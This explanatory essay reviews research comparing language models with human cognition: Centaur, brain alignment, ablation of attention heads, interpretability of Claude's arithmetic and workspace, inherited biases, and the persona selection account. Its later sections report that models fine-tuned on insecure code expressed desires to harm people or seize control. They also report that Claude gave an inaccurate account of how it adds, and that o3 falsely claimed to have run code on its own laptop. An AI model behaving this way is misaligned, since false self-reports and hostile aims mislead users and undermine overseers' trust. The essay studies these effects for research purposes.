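Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They kept the original weights fixed and trained additional ones amounting to 0.15% of the total.

The training data, called Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens. The text explains the task and what the keys do, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points they got. Training adjusted the new weights only to predict the participants' responses, not the instructions or the outcomes.

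Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, such as models of how people weigh risks or learn from rewards. They also tested it on experiments that weren't in the training data. The scores below are average losses in predicting people's choices, so lower is better.

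| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure: three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. The difference is modest for a single choice, but Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. The specialised model for the three-option test was at a disadvantage because the researchers had fitted it to a two-option task. Its loss of 0.98 is only a little better than the 1.10 that random guessing would give.

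In these tests Centaur could see a participant's earlier choices, so Binz and colleagues also ran it with its own earlier choices as input instead. In a game with two slot machines, it scored about as well as people and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In another task, based on economic games, it correctly predicted the moves of human players 64% of the time and those of artificial players 35% of the time. The original human participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict. These simulations are stronger evidence of a behavioural match than the prediction scores, but they cover only a few tasks.

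### Predicting choices without the task

Two researchers at Zhejiang University, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depended on the task it was supposed to be doing. They chose the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial and choice.
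- They removed everything except the choices, leaving a sequence of key presses such as J, I, J.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever came before or after.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions. It also did so with the false instructions, although a participant who obeyed them would have pressed J throughout. Given only the key presses, it beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so the text did affect its predictions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

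The three tests don't support that conclusion equally well. Without the instructions, a reader could still work out much of the gardening task from descriptions of trees, key presses and points. The result with false instructions is also hard to interpret, because the text then showed a participant who sometimes pressed I. A good predictor could infer that this person was ignoring the instructions and expect them to continue. The test does show that Centaur doesn't act as an obedient participant would, but it was trained to predict recorded choices.

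The bare key presses are the strongest evidence because they contain no trees, points or rules. People repeat and alternate their choices in predictable ways. If someone choosing between two keys repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a program that always gives the previous key a probability of 80% will have a loss of 0.50. This is lower, and so better, than the specialised models' average of 0.56 across the experiments, even though the program uses no information about the task. The participant may have been comparing trees, so accurate predictions can come from a process quite unlike the one that produced the choices.

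*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu, also supports this. Centaur beat specialised models when the text contained no task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in successive choices. This weakens the evidence from the magic carpets, because a model that relied mainly on the sequence of choices would cope with a new story by ignoring it. The simulations are harder to explain this way, because Centaur had to generate the whole sequence itself.

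The comparison with specialised models had another weakness. Each of those models used the same settings for every participant, whereas Centaur could adjust to a participant's habits from the earlier trials in the text. Some of its lead may come from this adjustment, which is useful for prediction, but we learn little from it about how people in general solve the task.

Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Science* (2025) reported that it could recall far more digits than people can and react faster than they can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment make the model behave in wildly implausible ways, and that even a model without this fault might explain nothing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating Centaur's success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that its mechanisms resemble human ones.

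Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Liu and Ding. In their original paper, they call Centaur a model of human cognition but leave turning it into a theory as the next step. They also give an example of how a predictor could help with that step without working as people do. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts had rated. The language model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that blended the two strategies fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and unlike Centaur, it could be read and understood.

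### When larger models match people better

In contrast to the reading results, *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more recent language models generally came closer to people's average answers. This much broader comparison gave 50 models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging what caused an accident or what another person believes, without training them on the results. The models improved much more slowly on these experiments than on tests of mathematics and programming.

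The match was still far from complete. On the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of half the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. On the video experiments, the best model reached 43%. The models also gave nearly the same answer each time, whereas people differed from one another, so the researchers had to ask the models directly to predict the distribution of people's answers.

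The two trends may be compatible. Oh and Linzen's curve also rises at first, because many words are harder to predict for a weak model than for people. The fit gets worse only once the model predicts text too well. Many of the questions in Wu and colleagues' experiments have no objectively correct answer. When several people have contributed to an accident, for instance, a model can't become better than people at deciding who is to blame, as it can at guessing "Tupelo". A more capable model may understand the situation better, and so give an answer closer to most people's.

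## Comparing the insides of models with human brains and behaviour

Some researchers look inside a model for the steps that produce its answers. They can study a transformer far more thoroughly than they can study a person, because they can switch off any part of it and ask the same question again. With a healthy volunteer, they usually record electrical signals from the scalp or measure blood flow in the brain, and they can't remove a piece of cortex to see what depends on it.

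Some studies compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings. Others look for the parts of a model that make it answer as people do, or test whether its organisation matches a theory of the human mind.

### Two ways to measure brain alignment

*Brain alignment* is a statistical correspondence between a model's internal activity and recorded brain activity. One common method tries to predict the recording from the model. People listen to a story in a scanner, and the experimenters run the same story through a transformer, which produces a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token. For each point in the brain, a program then looks for weights that make a sum of the model's numbers come as close as possible to the recorded signal:

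predicted signal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the model's numbers for the current stretch of the story, and the w's are the fitted weights. This formula is called a linear map because it only multiplies and adds. The experimenters fit the weights on part of the story and use them to predict the signal during the rest. They need the separate part because several thousand adjustable weights can fit almost any short recording. The model's score for that point in the brain is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals.

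The other method compares patterns of similarity and doesn't need fitted weights. A brain area might respond almost identically to "cat" and "dog" but quite differently to "bus". If a model's vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close together and far from its vector for "bus", the brain area and the model are aligned, even though one's responses are voltages and the other's are numbers. Experimenters make one table of how much the brain's responses differ for every pair of items and another for the model, then correlate the two tables.

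In the early 2020s, several teams found that transformers did well on such measures. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain recordings better. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity in people listening to a podcast and concluded that brains and language models share computational principles, including continual prediction of the next word. That year, Caucheteux and King concluded more cautiously that brains and language algorithms "partially converge".

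But a high score doesn't show that a brain and a model compute in the same way. If we recorded a child and a calculator working through a page of sums, some signal in each would probably rise with the size of the numbers. We could then predict part of the child's recording from the calculator's, even if the calculator worked in binary. Antonello and Huth (2024) raised a related objection to the early findings, suggesting that language models fit brain data because the models have discovered generally useful features of language. That could be true even if the brain doesn't predict words.

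### Removing the brain-like heads

If brain-like parts of a model do the same work as the brain, the model's performance should suffer when researchers remove them. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested this on a task for which they had recordings from people. Participants saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to choose the eighth, in this case B, from four options. The eight patterns also included ABABCDC, which continues with D, and ABBAABB, which continues with A.

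The earlier study that supplied the recordings recruited 25 adults for up to 400 trials each and measured their eye movements and EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. Pinier and colleagues used the 600 milliseconds of EEG after each time a participant's gaze settled on part of the sequence. They averaged the signal over 17 electrodes at the front of the head and then over participants, which gave one waveform for each pattern. The eight patterns form 28 pairs, so the human data in the comparison were 28 measures of how much two waveforms differed.

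The models received the task as text, with words or symbols instead of icons. AAABAAA might become "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", for which the right answer is "risk". Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern, and the model had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. The 17 models had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights, and their accuracy ranged from 25% to 87.5%.

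Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head in these models three scores:

- The brain score measured how well the similarities between its outputs for the eight patterns matched the human ones.
- The causal score estimated how much the head helped the model find the answer. The researchers scrambled the pattern in a prompt, put back the head's output from intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. For most models they used a faster approximation of this test.
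- The concept score measured whether the head responded to the pattern itself, whether the items were English words, German words or symbols.

The brain score was almost unrelated to the causal score. Their correlation averaged 0.017 across the 17 models and was never above 0.077. The brain score's correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10, but it was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

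Pinier and colleagues also examined which symbols the brain-like heads attended to. Among the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama 3.1 70B, seven attended more to symbols that were repeated in the sequence, and nine attended more to a symbol that occurred only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. The researchers called these repetition heads and novelty heads, and found similar heads of both kinds in the other models.

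They then removed heads, highest-scoring first, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of heads at random. The table gives the largest difference, averaged over the models.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Largest causal effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
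| Most brain-like | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Most like the repetition heads | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Most like the novelty heads | At most 0.3 points | Any share tested |

The top row is unsurprising, since the researchers chose those heads for their effect on the answer. But it shows that performance on the task depends largely on a fairly small share of the heads, and that most of these can't be identified by their brain score. Still, over the first 30% of heads removed, removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models.

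The novelty heads are the clearest example of a similarity to people that contributes little to accuracy. Their attention correlated with where people looked, at 0.37 on average and positively in every model. Yet removing them usually lowered accuracy less than removing heads at random. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 heads at random typically left it below 50%. A head can attend to a symbol without affecting the answer. Softmax makes its attention weights add up to 1, so it must attend to something even if later layers hardly use the result.

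The match with people's gaze is also ambiguous. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs only once is the answer, and most of the agreement came from those five. People may have looked at that symbol because it stood out or because they had already worked out that it came next.

Pinier and colleagues point out that they used one task and one summary of the EEG. Other electrodes, other moments or a brain scanner might have picked out different heads. People inspected the sequence at their own pace, so the signal can reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. Averaging over participants also hides any differences in how they solved the problem. In the model, removing a head may do little damage because other heads perform the same function. The study is therefore stronger evidence that brain alignment should not be treated as a sign of shared computation than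 that no shared computation exists.

Two other studies cited by Pinier and colleagues found a closer connection between alignment and performance. Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained a model to predict brain activity badly, and its performance on other tasks got worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience to locate the language units of several models, and found that these units mattered to the models' performance and were more brain-like than units chosen at random. Pinier and colleagues see no contradiction, because neither study ranked a model's parts by their resemblance to brain activity during a task and then tested the model on that same task. Resemblance to brain activity could identify the parts a model needs for language in general without identifying those that solve a particular puzzle.

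### Warm stew and cold coffee

A model's insides can also help explain why its answers resemble people's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people and models questions about everyday causes and effects. In one question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the experimenters replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

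This is a content effect, like those in the experiments on logical arguments, but the questions here concern ordinary physical situations. The main set had 433 questions in 11 categories. Some asked about the outcome of an action, others about its cause, and others about directions, such as whether Chicago is still north of Ali after he turns around (it is). The 142 participants answered 55 questions each and were right 71% of the time. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

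The 46 models often did worse on the same kinds of question. Gemma 4 12B's scores across the categories and the two forms of question had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, the closest match of any model, although it answered only about 61% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, but both matched people's answers less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. As with reading times, models that outperformed people were worse at predicting human behaviour. Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend, but many of their questions had no right answer.

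Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause of the match. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed a relation that mattered to the answer and three that changed only a detail. "The painting is north of Ali" might become "The painting is south of Ali" in the former case and "The mountain is north of Ali" in the latter. They copied the activity of one attention head at a time from the altered question into a run on the original, and measured how the model's preference for the right answer changed. Heads that reacted more to the relation counted as abstraction-sensitive, and heads that reacted more to the detail counted as content-sensitive. (The paper sometimes calls them neurons, but they are attention heads.)

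The models contained both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better, even after the researchers controlled for question type and how common the wording was. Removing these heads from Gemma quickly weakened its match with people, while removing the abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random heads did. Tests on other models gave similar results, as did a new set of questions that differed only in details such as whether they mentioned coffee or stew.

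These results support the claim that content-sensitive heads make the models resemble people, with two reservations. First, removing those heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the others, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. Content-sensitive heads tended to lie in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, whereas the randomly chosen heads came from anywhere in the network. Second, the set where only details changed favoured content-sensitive heads by design, because a head that ignored details couldn't have explained why people did well on coffee and badly on stew.

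### Are people matching patterns too?

Studdiford and Lupyan draw the bolder conclusion that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. They mean that the whole situation, with all its details, calls up a familiar response, without the mind first extracting an abstract relation and then applying a rule. They think this suits ordinary life, where details usually matter. They argue, roughly, that people and models make the same consistent errors, that content-sensitive parts of the models produce the match, and that people therefore probably work in a similar way.

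The last step, inferring a shared process from shared behaviour, is weaker because Gemma learned from text by people who expect stew to be on a stove. It could have learned to give their answers without sharing the process behind them, much as a program trained on children's homework could learn to write 242. Removing attention heads shows how Gemma arrives at a human-like answer, but there was no equivalent experiment on the participants.

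People may also have understood the question differently. A speaker who mentions that Ali turned on the stove usually has a reason, and with stew the obvious one is that Ali is about to heat it. Someone who assumes this and answers "warmer" may be reasoning carefully about Ali's intentions, kitchens and heat. The same person could answer "colder" for the coffee because people rarely heat coffee on a stove. A detailed mental model would thus produce a content effect too, because it includes what people normally do with coffee and stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions are inherently somewhat ambiguous, and that other researchers attribute similar errors to sound reasoning with limited time and memory.

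They don't claim that people lack abstract models of the world, and they note that someone who makes one of these mistakes can step back and recognise it. They also don't conclude that the more accurate models reason more abstractly. They suggest that those models have learned to choose abstractions that suit the task, but couldn't check this without access to the models' internal activity. Their results do undermine a common argument against language models. If changing an irrelevant detail leads people to make mistakes too, then a model's mistakes after such a change are not evidence that it reasons differently from us.

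### How Claude adds 36 and 59

There is less doubt about the method people learn for arithmetic, since schools teach it explicitly. To add 36 and 59, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did the same sum in a single forward pass.

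The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network, made up of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. The main steps were these:

1. One set of features worked with rough sizes. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gave a sum somewhere around 92.
2. At the same time, other features worked with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5.
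3. Later features combined the two results. If the rough estimate covers the ten numbers from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

The two routes run in parallel, with no carrying step. The rough estimate supplies the information that a child gets by carrying a 1. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. Its training text contains many explanations of how people add, so it could learn to give one without using the method it describes.

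This is one of the clearest known cases of a model succeeding at a task by a different process from the one people use, although people can do the individual steps. Most adults know that 6 + 9 is 15 without working it out, and many can see that 36 + 59 must be a little under 100. They could even combine the two in the same way as Claude, but the overall procedure differs.

That difference would be hard to discover from errors alone. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85. Claude would also answer 85 if its rough estimate were ten too low, covering 78 to 87, because 85 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. Only the tracing could show that the same mistake had different causes.

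The tracing uses an approximation of the network, which may leave out parts of the real computation, and it covers only one older model answering in one pass. If the same model wrote out the columns and the carried digit before answering, its procedure might be much closer to the child's.

### A workspace in the middle layers

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a different kind of likeness, in how a model organises what it knows at a given moment. They were looking for an equivalent of the *global workspace*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain conscious thought. On this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain, mostly in parallel and without our awareness. Information that enters a shared workspace becomes available to all of them, and we can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language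 models* (2026) illustrates the difference between unconscious and conscious processing by contrasting the unnoticed circuits that adjust a reader's posture with a deliberate plan to go shopping.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started with the fact that people can usually report what is in their workspace. They looked for internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's final vectors:

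J = average of (change in final vector ÷ small change in the vector at this layer)

The average covers the same token and later ones, across 1,000 different prompts, so it captures a general disposition to output a word rather than an effect specific to one text. J is a matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one vector into another. Applying J to the vector at a middle layer, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of the words the model is disposed to output.

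Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the small set of word-related directions active at any moment. The set typically contains about 25 directions, which together account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time.

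To test whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well, the researchers built representations of the hidden concepts without using the lens. They split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which held only about 10–15% of the variation, changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

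Much of the model's other work doesn't depend on the J-space. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with that for "French". The model said the passage was in French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero, while the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text held results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

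These findings are compatible with the addition example, because a model could go through the same intermediate results as a person even if it did each sum differently. When another Claude model, Opus 4.5, had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, which is the order in which a person would reach them. This doesn't tell us how the model got from 4 + 17 to 21, and it may have used an estimate and a last digit, as in the addition example. Swapping number words in the J-space also failed more often than swapping countries. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider is that the model computes with small numbers outside the workspace.

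### How much of the human workspace is there?

Anthropic studied its own models, but it invited outside researchers to reply and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Another reply, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, came from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain. They call the work a landmark but list several ways the J-space differs from the human workspace.

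In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace all at once. A faint image either triggers a widespread burst of activity or fades unnoticed, an effect known as ignition. After the neuroscientists asked for a test of this, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model artificial mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit...". In the early layers, the activity followed the proportions of the mixture. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it settled on one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

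The human workspace also holds very little, typically three or four items by their account. Several of the 25 words in the J-space may describe the same thing, and a later analysis found about six coherent ideas in total. The model was somewhat less accurate when asked to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, as expected if both needed the same limited space.

The physical arrangement is less alike. According to the theory, the brain's workspace relies on cells with long connections between distant regions, and activity circulating among those regions sustains a thought. A transformer has no special units for its J-space and no such circulation within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache suggest, however, that its successive layers can perform some of the same functions.

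They count the addition example as a possible point of resemblance, because people also often misdescribe their own thinking. In choice blindness experiments, participants fail to notice that the experimenter has swapped the option they chose, and may then explain a choice they never made. On this view, a model that adds one way and describes a different method shares a human failing, even though it doesn't add the way we learn at school.

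Patrick Butlin, of the non-profit Eleos AI Research, and three colleagues wrote a more cautious reply. They distinguish three claims:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form one connected stream, in which what is there now affects what enters next and shared mechanisms pass it on.
- The stream works like the brain's workspace, collecting information from separate specialised modules and sending it back to all of them.

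Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the claim about availability. They see signs of a connected stream but are not convinced that one exists, and they note that nobody has shown that the model has separate modules of the kind the theory describes. One of their worries is that the lens selects directions that have a large effect on the model's later output. We should expect such directions to have wide effects elsewhere in the network, and they could produce those effects through many unrelated mechanisms. Because the lens is also tied to the model's vocabulary, it can miss a concept such as "sheepdog" that takes several tokens to write, and it may list "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" separately.

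Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has experiences, and they agree that its workspace shares only some of the brain's architecture. The likeness they found is real but coarse. It concerns which information a system can report and reuse, and provides little evidence about the steps the system takes with that information. There could also be many differences in what is easy for people and for models, since some tasks that needed the J-space would not seem to people to need deliberate thought.

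It is unclear where this likeness comes from. The base model already had something like a workspace before post-training, so training it to act as an assistant didn't create the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution that both brains and machines develop when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. But Claude also learned from text by people who hold a topic in mind and report their thoughts, and learning to predict such text might favour a similar arrangement. A network trained on data that no person wrote could help separate these explanations. Researchers would need a different lens to examine it, because this one describes a model's internal state in words.

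## What human text passes on to a model

A model trained on children's homework could pick up several things. It could learn that pupils often forget to carry, which is *knowledge* of how people reason. It could forget to carry when someone asks it for 47 × 6, which is a *tendency* to reason as they do. It could also excuse the mistake by writing that it was never good at maths in school, which is part of a human-like *character*.

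A model can inherit one of these without the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe the school method of addition but didn't use it to add 36 and 59. A model may also recognise a biased answer and still give one. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models adopt human biases and often exaggerate them. It reports that models easily pass many tests that ask about prejudice openly but still show prejudice in less direct tests. It adds that training on human preferences reduces open prejudice but doesn't seem to reduce the hidden kind.

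### Two base models with their instructions swapped

Researchers can find out which stage of training produces a tendency by changing one stage and keeping the other the same. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had already turned each into an assistant by training it on a different set of example instructions and responses. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, contains conversations with several turns, while T5's set, Flan, contains single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each set three times, using different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

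They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases. Each test compared a neutral prompt with one that should trigger the bias. One test was for anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. Its neutral prompt asked what allocation the model would choose, while the other prompt first asked whether the model meant to allocate more than 74%, then asked the same question. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning that the model was biased in the same direction as people and a negative score meaning the opposite.

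Models that shared a base model had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instructions. The silhouette score, which measures how well items fit their groups, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instructions, and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instructions only adjust them.

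The groups were loose, since a silhouette score of 1 would mean tight, well-separated groups. The instructions also seem to matter more than the conclusion suggests. For the three biases with scores from before and after instruction training, both base models started close to zero. After training on their original instructions, they scored as high as 0.53. Pretraining may determine which biases a model can develop, but in these cases further training brought them out. Alternatively, base models may answer questions too erratically for a bias to show.

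The study can't establish whether the biases came from people. Both base models learned from human text, and the study included no base model trained on anything else for comparison. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures and sizes, so the difference between them may not come from their texts at all. Two of the biases even seem hard to explain by simple inheritance, because the models showed opposite tendencies although both had learned from human writing. T5 tended in the human direction on both the certainty effect, an extra preference for sure outcomes, and the influence of believability on judgements of valid arguments. OLMo tended in the opposite direction on both, and most retrained versions of each model showed the same tendencies as their base model.

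### Copying what people reportedly chose

A model's training text includes descriptions of human behaviour, such as research papers on biases, as well as the behaviour itself. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how such descriptions affect GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model. In four studies, they put a description of people's choices in the prompt and then asked the model to choose for itself.

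In one study, models read that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were objectively equal, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choices, so they don't show that people like Tenits better. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the sure payment more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. When the two names were swapped in the prompt, the models' preference switched too.

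The effect was about as strong as in another of the studies, where people really did favour one currency and took 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In that study, 37.5% of runs followed people's preference when doing so involved no loss, but only 17% did when it meant accepting a sure payment worth half as much as the lottery.

Yechiam and Tarabeih call the result with uninformative choices illogical. But they also told the model in the prompt that people "tend to treat them differently", and a reader who believed this would look for that difference in the examples that followed. The researchers didn't give the same text to people, who might have drawn the same conclusion.

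The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose someone accepts a coin toss that could win them $6 or lose them $4, but refuses when the possible loss is $5. A dollar lost then matters to them between 1.2 (6/5) and 1.5 (6/4) times as much as a dollar won. Yechiam and Tarabeih use the midpoint, 1.35, as a measure of loss aversion, where 1 means none.

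Qwen's average was 1.74 when the prompt described an invented experiment with loss-averse participants, and about 0.94 when it described participants who sought gains. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no real difference. In the last study, the prompt contained the abstract of a published review. GPT-4o's average was 1.79 after an abstract that reported 1.96 for people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's choices followed the abstracts too, but much more weakly.

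Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies by teaching models those biases. Bini and colleagues similarly found that a summary of research on human biases made models' answers more human-like. But the prompts with abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the abstract was doing as instructed. All four studies also changed the prompt, not the training data. GPT-4o's pretraining data almost certainly included many papers on loss aversion, yet without an abstract the model's average was only 1.09, and Qwen leaned slightly towards gains. If pretraining on these papers did make the models loss averse, little of that effect remained when they were tested.

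### The Assistant as a character

The most developed account of what models inherit is mainly about character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a view that they credit largely to earlier writers. A *persona* is a character that a language model can simulate in text, such as a real person, a fictional villain or a robot from a film. Their argument has four steps:

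1. Predicting text requires a model of the people in it. In one story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore produces a network that can simulate many personas.
2. A developer can turn this network into a rough assistant without further training. The developer writes a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network supplies the Assistant's lines.
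3. Post-training changes what sort of character the Assistant is. Each example of a good response makes the network's version of the Assistant more like someone who would give that response.
4. The finished product therefore behaves largely as that character would.

A strong version of the third step treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant. A character's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how likely that character was to give the response, divided by the sum of these products for all the characters. The invented figures below show what could happen after a response that slips an unrequested security flaw into a program.

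| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 89% | 1% | 20% |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 67% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 13% |

The Assistant is now most likely careless, but it is also 13 times more likely to be malicious than before, and a malicious character would do harm outside programming too. If the user had asked for a flawed program, all three characters might have been equally likely to write one, and the probabilities would have stayed the same. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, because post-training seems to do more than reweight characters the network already had.

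### What the account explains

Experiments have produced both of these results. Models trained to write insecure code also produced text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. When researchers used the same code but changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the models did not become broadly misaligned. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The persona account explains this easily, since a person who used those names would probably have lived then.

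In the comments on a LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the post's account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the models had stayed harmless, the account's supporters could have called that a success. Someone defending the post replied that what matters is whether malice becomes more likely than before. In the table it does, even though carelessness is the best explanation of the flaw. The reader was right to ask for predictions made in advance, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

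A change in training text can also change the Assistant directly. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another study they cite, the assistant behaved worse when researchers added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved ones. This is some of the best evidence that text passes on a character, because the researchers varied the text. It also shows how a paper on biases could affect a model through training, although such a paper describes people, not the Assistant.

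Marks and colleagues also point to how assistants describe themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short version of the argument, says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that developers don't have to work to instil it. But the assistants' remarks are weaker evidence than the training experiments. A network could write "our ancestors" because the phrase is common in explanations of human evolution, without simulating a person who has ancestors.

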